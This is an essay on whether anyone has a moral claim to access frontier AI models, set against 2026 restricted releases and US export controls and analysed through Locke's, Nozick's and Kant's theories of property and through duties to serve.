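# Whether anyone has a moral claim to access frontier AI systems

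## What is being claimed, and against whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies have held such models back before. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages in 2019, partly because it worried about propaganda. In 2026 the practice became much larger. Companies released their strongest models first, and some versions only, to chosen companies and governments, and the United States began to decide who could be chosen. That raised the question of whether the people, firms and states left out have a moral claim to access. A moral claim is an entitlement that puts a duty on someone else, whether or not any law recognises it. Refusing someone access wrongs them if they have such a claim and only disappoints them otherwise.

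### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to release it generally. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying by others for access, after which more than 200 companies and governments had it. Most of that growth came on 2 June, when Anthropic added power, water and healthcare enterprises and, reportedly, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program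 to 150 more organizations* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5, which has filters that block dangerous uses, to everybody, and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those filters lifted.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control order from the US Commerce Department. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round the filters. Because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order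 followed no transparent statutory process.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after a government approval on 26 June, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

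The government intervened in an OpenAI release in the same fortnight. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a group of partners, numbering about 20 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). About a week later, unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from either firm. The White House called participation voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that Glasswing and OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, now needed government approval for their partner lists.

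In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a wider scheme with three tiers of vetted access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals can apply for only one of the tiers, and the US government helps review every new organisation that seeks the Specialized Access tier. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which is open to all users, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). As of December 2026, an ordinary customer can therefore use Anthropic's newest model, but only with its filters on.

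### Four levels of access

"Access" can mean four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The most modest claim is to a share of the benefits of frontier AI, which people can receive without using a model. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used in many firewalls, for 27 years. The maintainers fixed it, and everyone who installs the fix is safer, whether or not they have used the model. Cheaper medicines or a cash payment from a developer's profits would also be benefits of this kind.

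The next claim is to use of the safeguarded version, such as Fable. Its filters are smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. At the June launch Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. A lawyer or an accountant loses almost nothing to the filters, but a virologist lost nearly everything new in the model, since at launch most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker one.

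In a trusted access programme, the developer checks applicants and gives those it approves the less restricted version, such as Mythos, with some filters lifted. Which filters it lifts depends on the user. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for its Glasswing partners, and planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology filters and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. Under the October rules, Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access after granting it.

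The most demanding level is access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and neither the developer nor a government can switch that copy off remotely. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models private. Some other developers, including the Chinese company Alibaba with its Qwen models, publish theirs. Published models are usually estimated to be some months behind the frontier, though RUSI regards the data for that lag as contested.

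An argument that succeeds at one of these levels can fail at the next. For example, a patient's need for a new drug is a reason to give her the drug, but hardly a reason to give her the weights of the model that helped design it.

### Claims, liberties and legal rights

People use the word "right" for several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. A person has a claim when someone else has a duty to them. Somebody drowning within easy reach of a passer-by has a claim to the passer-by's help, and a passer-by who keeps walking wrongs them.

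A liberty requires less of others. No one may stop the holder, but no one has to help. This is the ordinary sense of the word, which includes some protection from interference. Hohfeld used it more narrowly, to mean only that the holder has no duty to refrain. A security researcher who downloads Qwen has a liberty to run it on her own computer, but nobody owes her the computer.

A legal right exists because some law confers it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the EU's AI Office may require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Legal rights and moral claims can each exist without the other. English law imposes no general duty on passers-by to rescue someone who is drowning, but few people conclude that the drowning person has no moral claim to help. Conversely, Anthropic treated the order of 12 June as a legal directive and obeyed it, but still thought it was a mistake.

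People who demand "open access" to AI may be asserting a liberty, which would require governments to leave willing buyers and sellers alone, or a claim, which would require a company to serve people it would rather not serve. The claim needs a much stronger argument.

Most claims worth defending here are pro tanto, meaning that they carry weight but can be outweighed. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at noon but stops on the way to help at a road accident. She is right to break the promise, but it still carried weight, which is why she owes her friend an explanation and why it would have been wrong to break it to take a nap.

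The thirteen days between OpenAI's preview and its general release can be read the same way. Someone needed to justify the delay to the waiting customers only if they had a claim to access. If they had a pro tanto claim, the government's testing had to be a good enough reason for a thirteen-day delay, and a year's delay would have needed a better one. So showing that a restriction was justified does not show that those it kept out had no claim.

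### The claimants

Five groups have a plausible complaint, and they do not all want the same level of access.

- Individuals mostly want the safeguarded version, for work, study or private use. By Anthropic's account it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when the June order came. A smaller number, such as independent researchers who hunt for software flaws, want fewer filters.
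- Rival firms want what their competitors have. Axios observed that advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure and now comes from access to models as well. Even a firm with vetted access may find it too narrow: as of October Anthropic did not yet let such firms sell products built on it. Rival AI developers may want a model's answers as training material, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic's filters try to block.
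- Defenders of computer systems include hospitals, water utilities and the volunteers who maintain free software. They want the less restricted version, because ordinary filters can interrupt legitimate defensive work such as analysing malware, and because attackers may sooner or later have comparable tools.
- Safety researchers want to test models rather than to profit from them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define it, RUSI points out. The evaluators' claim is peculiar in that it rests on other people's interests: the public needs someone independent to check the model.
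- Foreign states speak for their citizens and also for their own security. The June order demonstrated to America's allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight. A government that takes this seriously has a reason to want weights, since a service always leaves the supplier's government with a hand on the switch.

### The developer and the state

Suppose a German hospital wants to check its systems for flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic could have offered it Mythos Preview but chose a short list of others instead. On 12 June, Anthropic was willing to sell it Fable 5, but the US government forbade the sale. The hospital goes without both times, but its first complaint is that Anthropic declined to offer it access, and its second is that the government blocked a willing seller.

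The hospital demands that Anthropic supply a service, use computing power on it and accept some risk of misuse. It has to show that Anthropic owes it this, despite a strong presumption that sellers may choose their customers. The strength of that presumption depends on what a developer owns in its model. The hospital demands only that the government not interfere in a deal that it and Anthropic both wanted. A liberty to make that deal is enough to require the government to justify interfering. The government cannot reply that it owns the model. It has to identify a danger to its own citizens or to others and show that the ban reduces it.

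The second complaint is complicated by the fact that the hospital is foreign. Many people think a state owes foreigners much less help than it owes its own citizens, but may not harm or obstruct them just because they are foreign. On that view, the hospital's complaint keeps most of its force if a ban on sales obstructs it, but is weaker if the ban merely controls what leaves the country, as export rules for weapons do. The June order seems to do some of both. It was an export control, but it also applied to foreigners living in the United States, who are subject to American law and in most cases cannot vote on it. American users also lost access to the models, although the order did not name them. Their complaint is mainly against the government, since shutting the models down was Anthropic's only sure way to comply immediately, but someone could fairly ask why a company selling worldwide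 had no way to tell which of its customers were foreign.

Resolving a complaint against the government often leaves the complaint against the company unresolved, and vice versa. When the government lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, not on its order, and both Anthropic and the government review applications to Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. A rejected applicant may not learn which of them refused, which makes it harder to complain to the right party but doesn't excuse either one.

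### Why serving one user can mean not serving another

Copying a model's weights leaves the owner with a working model, though the owner may lose secrecy or customers. Using a model, by contrast, occupies expensive chips while it answers, and the computing power spent, called inference compute, can't be recovered. If a developer's chips can handle only a thousand long jobs at once, one more job means that either the new applicant or another user has to wait.

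Anthropic's terms reflect its limited capacity. In June it included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which it planned to charge for use until it had the capacity to include it again. In October subscribers on its Max plans could use at most half their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos combined before paying extra. OpenAI planned to offer its fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol to select customers while it expanded capacity.

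Anton Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, which predates the June order, builds a general argument on this scarcity. Software companies sell worldwide because each additional customer costs them almost nothing. Frontier AI developers need chips for each new customer and are already short of them, so Leicht calls access a zero-sum game. He argues that foreign buyers therefore have little bargaining power, and that American firms may get first call on American models. He does not think falling costs will solve the problem, because they make last year's abilities cheap, while firms and defenders competing with one another need this year's, which have been getting more expensive.

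List prices so far are evidence against Leicht's last point. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic set the price of a million output tokens at $125 for Mythos Preview, $50 for Mythos 5 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, a fall of about two thirds in seven months, while the models improved. These prices do not quite refute him, because they may differ from the cost of running the models, and a model that can work alone for days may use far more tokens than its predecessor did. "Zero-sum" is too strong over any longer period, because companies can build more data centres, as Leicht urges. But the supply of chips is limited at any given moment, and he is right that users compete for them.

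Copying a model's weights costs the owner roughly nothing, leaving aside lost sales and the danger of misuse, but answering requests uses limited computing capacity. This weakens the argument that people should have access because sharing costs the owner nothing. A developer could not serve everyone who asks, as much as they ask, so a claim to use a model can at most be a claim to a fair share of that capacity. The claims of a hospital, a start-up and a student then compete with one another as well as with the developer's wishes. The shortage also affects claims to the weights, since a government that obtained a frontier model's weights could not use them without a data centre able to run the model.

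## What a developer owns in a model

Anthropic could defend leaving the German hospital off its list in April 2026 by arguing that it made Mythos Preview, that people own what they make, and that an owner may turn anyone away for any reason or none. If all of that is true, the hospital has no grounds for complaint, however badly it needed the model.

The argument is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) illustrates it with Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and may close it to suit herself, even if the closure ruins the town. If her workers occupy the building, she can have the police remove them at public expense. Alabbar and Block (2026) welcome this kind of control in *Some General Remarks on Private Property*, where they count an owner's freedom to decide whom to trade with, and on what terms, among the main functions of private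 property. But a rule that lets one person ignore everyone else's needs, and has the public pay to enforce it, needs a justification. Defenders of a developer's right to exclude can appeal to the developer's work, the fairness of its deals, or the need to reward investment.

### The labour that went into it

The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), supposed that God had given the earth to humanity in common, so he had to explain how one man could own any part of it without asking the rest. He imagined a man gathering acorns. The acorns must be the man's by the time he has digested them, and Locke concluded that they became his when he picked them up, since no other moment seemed a better candidate. If the man had needed everyone's consent first, he would have starved.

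1. Each person owns their own person, and so owns their labour.
2. Someone who takes a thing out of the state nature left it in mixes their labour with it.
3. Nobody else has a right to that labour, so nobody else has a right to the thing it is now joined to.

Locke added that this holds at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others, a condition now called the Lockean proviso.

Anthropic's engineers did the work, but Locke would still credit it to Anthropic, since he counts the turf his servant cuts as his own. It is harder to say what the engineers mixed their labour with. Locke's gatherer starts with acorns that nobody owns, whereas a developer starts with chips it bought and a huge amount of text, most of which other people wrote. Its title to the chips comes from the seller, and the writers may have claims of their own. In one respect, though, a developer has a better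 case than Locke's farmer. Villagers who find a field fenced off have lost somewhere to graze their cows, but nobody could use Mythos before Anthropic trained it.

The third step is the weak one. The American libertarian Robert Nozick, who admired Locke, asked why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't a way of losing what I own rather than gaining what I don't. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't come to own the sea. Pouring in more juice doesn't seem to help. Philosophy Now's *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea* gives the example of the artists Christo and Jeanne-Claude, who wrapped Little Bay, in Sydney, in 95,600 square metres of fabric in 1969. They never claimed to own the bay, though the work took 17,000 hours.

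Locke's best reply is that useful labour improves things, whereas tomato juice does not improve the sea. He thought labour accounted for nine tenths of the value of most useful products, and on a fuller count for ninety-nine hundredths. A developer could claim an even higher share, because text and chips cannot find a flaw in OpenBSD until someone uses them to build a model. But if workers earn title by adding value, they should own the value they add, and a customer who pays the full price gives them that value. The hospital was not asking for free access to Mythos. So the labour argument gives more support to a developer's right to be paid than to a right to refuse someone who will pay.

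Part of Locke's argument may survive without the idea of mixing labour with things. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats mixing as rhetoric that strengthens other arguments for property. Liberty Fund's *John Locke on Commercial Society* (2021) concedes that a metaphor isn't an argument, but maintains that people own the fruits of their labour because the labour was theirs. That seems right about a woman who carves a spoon that her neighbour then takes, since he overrides her plans for it. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos would wrong Anthropic in a similar way, although Anthropic would still have its own copy. A hospital that asks to buy an account doesn't wrong Anthropic in this way.

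### Fair deals

Nozick (1974) argues in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that you can become entitled to a thing in only two ways, neither of which depends on how much anyone worked. You can justly acquire it when nobody owns it, or someone who is entitled to it can choose to transfer it to you. On this view, if people start with fair shares and then make voluntary deals, the result is fair, however unequal it is.

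Nozick starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is just. In his example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to spend them on him. People who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Nozick asks how they could have acquired a claim to part of his money.

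A frontier developer can give the same account of how it came to own its model. Investors risked their money, chip makers sold it chips, engineers accepted its salaries, and customers signed up. None of those deals took anything from the German hospital. This is probably the most natural defence of the developer. It gives a right to refuse access as well as a right to be paid, because for Nozick the core of owning a thing is the right to decide what happens to it.

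By Nozick's own standard, though, the deals must actually have been fair. A thief isn't entitled to the watches he stole just because his victims could have given them to him. Developers mostly took their training text from the internet without asking, and they can't defend this by saying the writers might have agreed if asked.

The British political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, traces ownership further back. He points out that sales transfer titles but cannot create them. Nobody makes anything out of nothing, so however many honest sales an object has been through, someone must first have taken something unowned and claimed it. The silicon in a chip, for example, was once sand that nobody owned. Cohen asks why that first taking wasn't a theft from everybody. His objection applies as much to the hospital's scanners as to Anthropic's chips, so it can't show that Anthropic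 in particular has to share. But it makes it harder to treat any owner's title as so clean that nobody may attach a condition to it.

### Can one person impose a duty on everyone?

Locke and Nozick both assume that one person can come to own something by acting alone. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant saw a difficulty in that, and *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* names Allan Gibbard, Arthur Ripstein and Jeremy Waldron among the modern philosophers who press it. If I make a field mine, everyone else gains a new duty to keep off it, without having agreed to it. But moral equals can't ordinarily impose duties on strangers.

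The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* uses an apple to explain why ownership is puzzling. If you snatch an apple out of my hand, you wrong me whether or not I own it, because you interfere with my body. But if I own the apple, you also wrong me by taking it from my tree while I am miles away and unaware. Kant thought this kind of right could exist fully only under a state, which binds everyone, including the owner, to respect what belongs to others. Without a state, whoever takes possession of a thing holds it only provisionally.

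Bas van der Vossen, in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, defends Locke. He thinks appropriating a thing creates no new duty and only changes the facts to which an old duty applies. When someone sits down on an empty bench, for example, passers-by must not shove them off, but only because they already had a duty not to shove people. *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* disagrees and argues that appropriation does create new obligations. The bench example also doesn't cover ownership that continues while the owner is away, since the duty not to shove lapses when the sitter goes home. Van der Vossen's answer works only if people already have a general duty to respect whatever others appropriate, which Kant's followers doubt.

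Eric Mack (2010), another defender of natural property rights, gives up part of this position in *The Natural Right of Property*. He believes that people have a right to make things their own, but that this right can be a right to have others follow the rules of some justifiable practice of property. His view is therefore closer to Kant's than one might expect, since both make ownership depend on rules that must be justified.

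This matters more for a model than for a spoon. While the weights are on Anthropic's guarded machines, they are like the apple in the hand, because anyone who wanted them would have to break in. Once a copy is outside, or a rival has learned from the model's answers, only a rule can settle who may do what with the copy or with what the rival learned. The developer's title still has value under Kant's objection, but the political process that settles the title may also settle its limits.

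### The need to reward investment

The remaining defence concerns future incentives. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and nobody would pay for it if everyone else could take the result for nothing. Future users would then have no model, so even they are better off if developers can exclude people. Locke made a similar point about farming. He reckoned that an enclosed acre produces at least ten times as much as a wild one, so a man who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. According to Liberty Fund (2021), van der Vossen reads the labour argument itself as a means of encouraging work that creates value for everybody.

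The argument matters especially for weights because the usual reason for property, settling conflicts over use, doesn't apply. If two farmers want to plough the same field in different ways, somebody has to decide, but people can use separate copies of the weights without any such conflict. Denying someone a copy therefore deprives them of its use, and the only benefits are reducing the risk of misuse and encouraging whoever might train the next model.

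The incentive argument justifies letting a developer refuse users only as far as is needed to attract investment. In an invented example, a model costs $2 billion to train, and its backers will fund it only if they expect at least $3 billion back, with the extra $1 billion compensating them for the risk of failure. They expect $5 billion if the developer may refuse anyone, and $4 billion if it must serve every hospital at the ordinary price and pay for checking them. They would still fund the model in the second case, so the incentive argument gives no reason to reject the duty to serve hospitals. If that duty cut the expected return to $2.5 billion, they would not fund the model, and the hospitals would have no model to use.

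Nobody knows these figures in advance, which is a serious practical problem. If a government imposes a duty after investors have paid for a model, it may do no harm to that model but a lot of harm to the next one, because investors will expect the government to do it again. This is a reason to announce duties early and let developers charge for what they supply, but not a reason to have no duties.

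The incentive argument is strong against a rival that wants to distil the model and sell a cheap copy, or a government that wants the weights without paying, but weak against a customer who pays the going rate and receives only answers. It hardly applies to April's decision. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from organisations that were lobbying to have it, which does not help a company recover its costs. If that decision was right, it was because the model was dangerous or because there was too little computing power to meet demand.

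### Losing one part of ownership

Even if Anthropic owns Mythos, that alone does not show that it may refuse the hospital access. The jurist Tony Honoré argued in 1961 that ownership is a bundle of rights whose contents vary from case to case. The four that matter here are the rights to use a thing, to exclude others from it, to sell it, and to earn an income from it. Some philosophers object that the bundle picture makes ownership look too easy to divide into separate rights, and many who accept the picture still regard the right to exclude as the most important right in the bundle.

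The law often takes away one of the rights that make up ownership, and we still call the person who holds the rest an owner. Where there is a right to roam, a landowner has to let walkers cross the hill but can still graze sheep on it, rent it out and sell it. The owner of a building in a historic district may live in it or turn it into a hotel but may not knock it down.

A developer can likewise lose some rights in a model and keep others. When the EU's AI Office demands access to a model to evaluate it, the developer loses only a little of its right to exclude others. A duty to serve any hospital that passes a security check would remove the developer's discretion over one class of customer, but leave it free to use the model, sell it and charge for it. Under the export control order of 12 June, Anthropic could still exclude whomever it wanted, but it could not sell to foreigners. It also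 lost some of its use of the models, because the order covered its own foreign employees.

Owners have the right to grant access as well as refuse it, so the more firmly someone believes in the developer's ownership, the worse that order looks. A libertarian who thinks the hospital had no complaint in April should think it had one in June.

The rights that make up ownership can't always be separated cleanly. If a government made Anthropic publish its weights, Anthropic would in theory keep its right to earn an income from the model. In practice, anyone with enough chips could sell the same service for less, because they would have no training costs to recover, and Anthropic would lose most of that income. Nobody could undo the release later.

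### What the law protects

Ordinary property law covers the chips and data centres that Anthropic owns or rents, and somebody who breaks in and takes a server is a burglar. The law treats the model's weights differently, so lawyers would not simply say that Anthropic owns its model.

A developer that keeps its weights private can protect them mainly as a trade secret. The law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids theft, bribery and breaches of confidence, but it doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently. The protection ends when the secret gets out. A patent, by contrast, bars even an independent inventor from using the invention until the patent expires.

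Copyright would give developers more protection, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think that developers probably have no copyright in their models' weights. Copyright covers expression, such as the words of a novel, and weights could count as purely functional, closer to a procedure than to a text. Most companies claim no ownership of their models' answers, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that they could. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a work must have a human author to qualify for American copyright. The case was about a picture, so it didn't decide the status of weights, but a developer claiming copyright in weights would now have to identify their human author.

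Developers rely on contracts instead. Their terms of use commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, though Henderson and Lemley observe that the same companies trained their own models on text scraped from others. They found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. They suspect developers have good reason not to, since some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows, and courts might also use antitrust law to strike down a ban on competing.

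Even a valid contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online, a stranger who has promised nothing may train on them. A right of way across a field binds the field's later owners, but a developer's restrictions do not bind whoever later obtains the model's answers. Henderson and Lemley do not regret this. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are bad than leave it to a company's terms, which can also deter honest researchers.

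It does not follow that outsiders are entitled to the weights. A baker has no copyright in the list of ingredients for her bread, and competitors may work it out, but she needn't tell them. Developers are in roughly that position. The law lets them keep the weights secret and sell what they can do with them, but it doesn't promise that nobody else will ever have the same thing. A duty to hand the weights to many people would endanger the secret, which is most of what the developer legally has, but a duty to let those people query the model would leave the secret intact.

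### The demand for a service

Answering questions, however, takes work. Henderson and Lemley remark that it isn't obvious what AI companies sell beyond access to the computing power that produces the answers. If that is so, the hospital that wants to use Mythos is asking more for a service than for a thing. Anthropic would have to keep providing that service, which is a very different demand from handing over a thing.

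| | Handing over the weights | Answering queries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's work | One transfer | Continues as long as the use does |
| Computing power | The recipient supplies it | The developer supplies it |
| Secrecy of the weights | At risk with every copy | Preserved |
| If the user turns out to be dangerous | Too late to withdraw | Can withdraw at any time |

A claim to the weights therefore conflicts mainly with the developer's property rights, while a claim to use the model conflicts mainly with the developer's freedom not to work for people it hasn't chosen. Many people who would readily limit property rights are more cautious about compelling work. Nozick equated the two. He argued that seizing the results of someone's labour is seizing hours of their life, and that a person with an enforceable claim on what others do becomes a part owner of them. He concluded that taxing earnings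 is on a par with forced labour. Most people reject that conclusion, but they can still be uneasy about ordering somebody to serve a customer.

Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick mentions a surgeon who is the only one able to perform a certain operation. The surgeon has taken nothing from his patients by being the only one, and on Nozick's theory they have no enforceable claim to his skill. Yet if he let a patient die because he preferred to play golf, most of us would say he had wronged the patient, even if we wouldn't have the police force him to operate. Nozick's argument is about force, so it doesn't show that the surgeon owes nothing.

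The law has compelled people to provide services for centuries. Under English common law, innkeepers had to take in travellers who could pay if there was a free room. Ferrymen could not choose their passengers freely, and the law of common carriers extended this duty to other transport. In the United States, almost all hospitals with emergency departments must stabilise patients who arrive in an emergency, even if they cannot pay. Doctors outside emergency departments are generally freer to choose their patients, but few think they may ignore a dying person.

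Nobody regards innkeepers as slaves, partly because they chose to keep inns and partly because the guests pay. AI developers also chose their business and are paid for it. Anthropic itself is a company, so it has no hours of life for anyone to seize, and its engineers can leave their jobs. Its models already answer questions for a very large number of strangers, so giving one more hospital the safeguarded version would hardly change its employees' work. Providing the less restricted version would be more of an imposition, because somebody has to check the hospital, decide which filters to lift and watch for misuse, and an engineer might reasonably object to helping a stranger with work that could get people killed.

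These precedents prove only that duties to serve can be legitimate. Innkeepers owed travellers a duty because travellers were far from home at nightfall and often had nowhere else to go. Showing that a hospital without Mythos is in a comparable position would take a separate argument. An innkeeper could also turn a traveller away if the inn was full or the traveller was drunk and looking for a fight, but not because he preferred guests of a higher class.

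## The Lockean proviso

Locke argues that labour makes the taker an owner, "at least where there is enough, and as good," left for others. Anyone shut out of a frontier model has reason to examine this condition, because it belongs to the same theory a developer would use to defend its ownership. If the condition applies to Mythos and Anthropic has not met it, the German hospital can complain without rejecting Locke's view of labour.

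### The river and the common

Locke explains the condition with a man drinking from a river. Nobody could think himself injured by the drinker, however much he drank, if a whole river of the same water remained. Locke thought early farmers were in the same position. While there was more good land than anyone could use, a man who fenced off a field did "as good as take nothing at all." The American philosopher Adam Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, points out that the drinker does remove some water. He must not worsen other people's situation, and the amount of water matters only because it affects that.

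Locke treated the English village common differently because it belonged to the people of a parish by agreement, so no one could enclose part of it without the others' consent. He added that what remained after an enclosure would not be as good for the others as the whole had been.

Philosophers disagree about how to read Locke's phrase "at least where." On Jeremy Waldron's reading, someone who leaves enough for others certainly owns what he takes, and someone who leaves too little may own it too. Similarly, a landlord who tells a tenant that she may park in the yard at least on Sundays hasn't forbidden her to park there on Mondays.

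Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, also sets out Waldron's other arguments. Four paragraphs after the phrase "enough, and as good", Locke considers the objection that a man could then take as much as he liked. He answers that a man may take only what he can use before it spoils, and doesn't mention leaving enough for others, which would be odd if he had just imposed that limit. Locke also thinks each person's first duty is to stay alive, but in a famine, a strict duty to leave enough for everybody else could require a man to starve beside food he had found. John Sanders adds that if "others" includes everyone who will ever live, nobody could take more than a scrap of land.

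Few scholars accept Waldron's reading. His opponents, who include John Simmons and Eric Mack, point out that Locke contrasts an early age of plenty, when there was "no room for quarrel," with later times of scarcity in which some people suffered injury. Locke also held that God gave the world to everyone in common, and he would have had little reason to mention that enough was left if the right to appropriate did not depend on it. Layman finds Waldron's case compelling, but agrees that Locke saw a wrong in a few people owning nearly everything. Layman thinks the wrong lies in the power this gives them over the rest.

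The hospital's argument works only if the proviso is a necessary condition of ownership. If the proviso is only sufficient, proving that Anthropic left too little for others would remove one defence of Anthropic's title and at most put the title in doubt. But whatever Locke meant, a person can believe that owners must not make others worse off, and Nozick assumed that any adequate theory of ownership would contain some condition of that kind.

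### Letting things spoil

Locke's other limit concerns waste. A man may own as much fruit or meat as he can use before it spoils, and anything beyond that "is more than his share, and belongs to others." If his venison rots, he has invaded his neighbour's share and is liable to punishment. Karl Widerquist counts up to three Lockean provisos but thinks we can treat them as one, with some simplification. That may work for land, but the developer of a model could leave plenty for everyone else and still let what it has go to waste.

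Andrew Jason Cohen (2010) reports in *A Conceptual and (Preliminary) Normative Exploration of Waste* that most writers think money left the spoilage limit with no practical effect. A farmer with too many apples can sell them and keep the coins, which don't rot.

Damstedt (2003) argues in *Limiting Locke* that Locke's limit on waste still matters a great deal for things that people can copy. He defines waste as a unit of a product that nobody uses. A farmer has a limited number of apples and can sell nearly all of them, but someone who writes a song has in effect produced an unlimited number of copies and will never sell them all. Damstedt concludes that the owner loses the right to exclude people from the copies that would otherwise go unsold and unused. He notes that earlier scholars were split between those who thought such goods are hardly ever wasted and those who thought they always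 are.

Suppose a developer trains a capable model and leaves it unused on a disk. The weights stay intact but lose much of their value, because a model that leads the field in April may be ordinary by the following spring. This is waste by Damstedt's definition. In *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993), the American legal scholar Wendy Gordon gives a similar case, in which the limit might forbid a misanthrope who has discovered a cure for cancer from destroying her notes.

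But Locke condemned a man for letting venison rot because a neighbour could have eaten it, and nobody else would have had this model if its developer had not trained it. Damstedt's argument also applies much better to copies of the weights than to the model's answers, since a developer whose chips are all busy isn't wasting answers it has no capacity to give. And a developer doesn't waste a dangerous model by withholding it, just as a farmer doesn't waste poisoned grain by keeping it off the market.

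The limit therefore applies only in a fairly narrow case, where the model is safe to offer, the chips would otherwise stand idle, and the maker withholds the model out of spite or indifference. Mythos Preview did not fit this case in April 2026, because Glasswing partners were using it and Anthropic had a safety reason for not offering it more widely.

### Nozick's weaker condition

Nozick gave the best-known modern version of the proviso. Sazonov (2024), in *The Entrepreneurial Theory of Ownership*, observes that Nozick never said which acts make someone an owner and discussed only conditions an answer would have to meet.

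Nozick starts with what others lose when someone claims something. If I claim a grain of sand on Coney Island, nobody else may now do as they like with it. This usually does them no harm, since plenty of sand is left, and they may even benefit from what I do with the grain. Nozick objects only if my claim leaves them worse off.

If I take the last free field, I can leave you worse off in two ways. You lose the chance to claim a field of your own, and you may also lose somewhere to graze your goat. A strict proviso would count both losses. Nozick counts only the loss of use, because the strict version threatens to abolish property altogether. Suppose Z is the first person to find no field left. Under the strict version, Y, who took the last one, wronged Z and so was not entitled to take it. But then X, who came before Y, took the last field that anybody was entitled to take, and so wronged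 Y. The same reasoning runs back to the first farmer. On Nozick's version the regress doesn't start, because Y did not wrong Z, provided Z can still graze a goat somewhere.

Nozick also needs a baseline for judging whether someone has been made worse off. His baseline is how well they would be doing if the thing had stayed unowned. An owner who has pushed someone below that level can put this right by compensating them.

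Nozick admits that he has not worked out the baseline in detail, but he expects it to be very low, because societies produce so much more with private property than without it. Jan Narveson, writing for Liberty Fund, says that quite a few of us would be dead in the state of nature. Nozick concludes that the question of a violation will arise only in catastrophes, and that a free market won't actually violate the proviso.

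In Nozick's main example, a man may not claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same holds if he fairly owned one of several holes and all the others dried up. He did nothing wrong, but Nozick thinks that every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, which limits what the owner may do later. So the owner of the only island in the area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser. Nozick thinks the owners in these cases never had a right to do these things, so need does not override their rights. Mack, also writing for Liberty Fund, likewise describes a proviso that may govern how owners use their property as well as how they acquire it.

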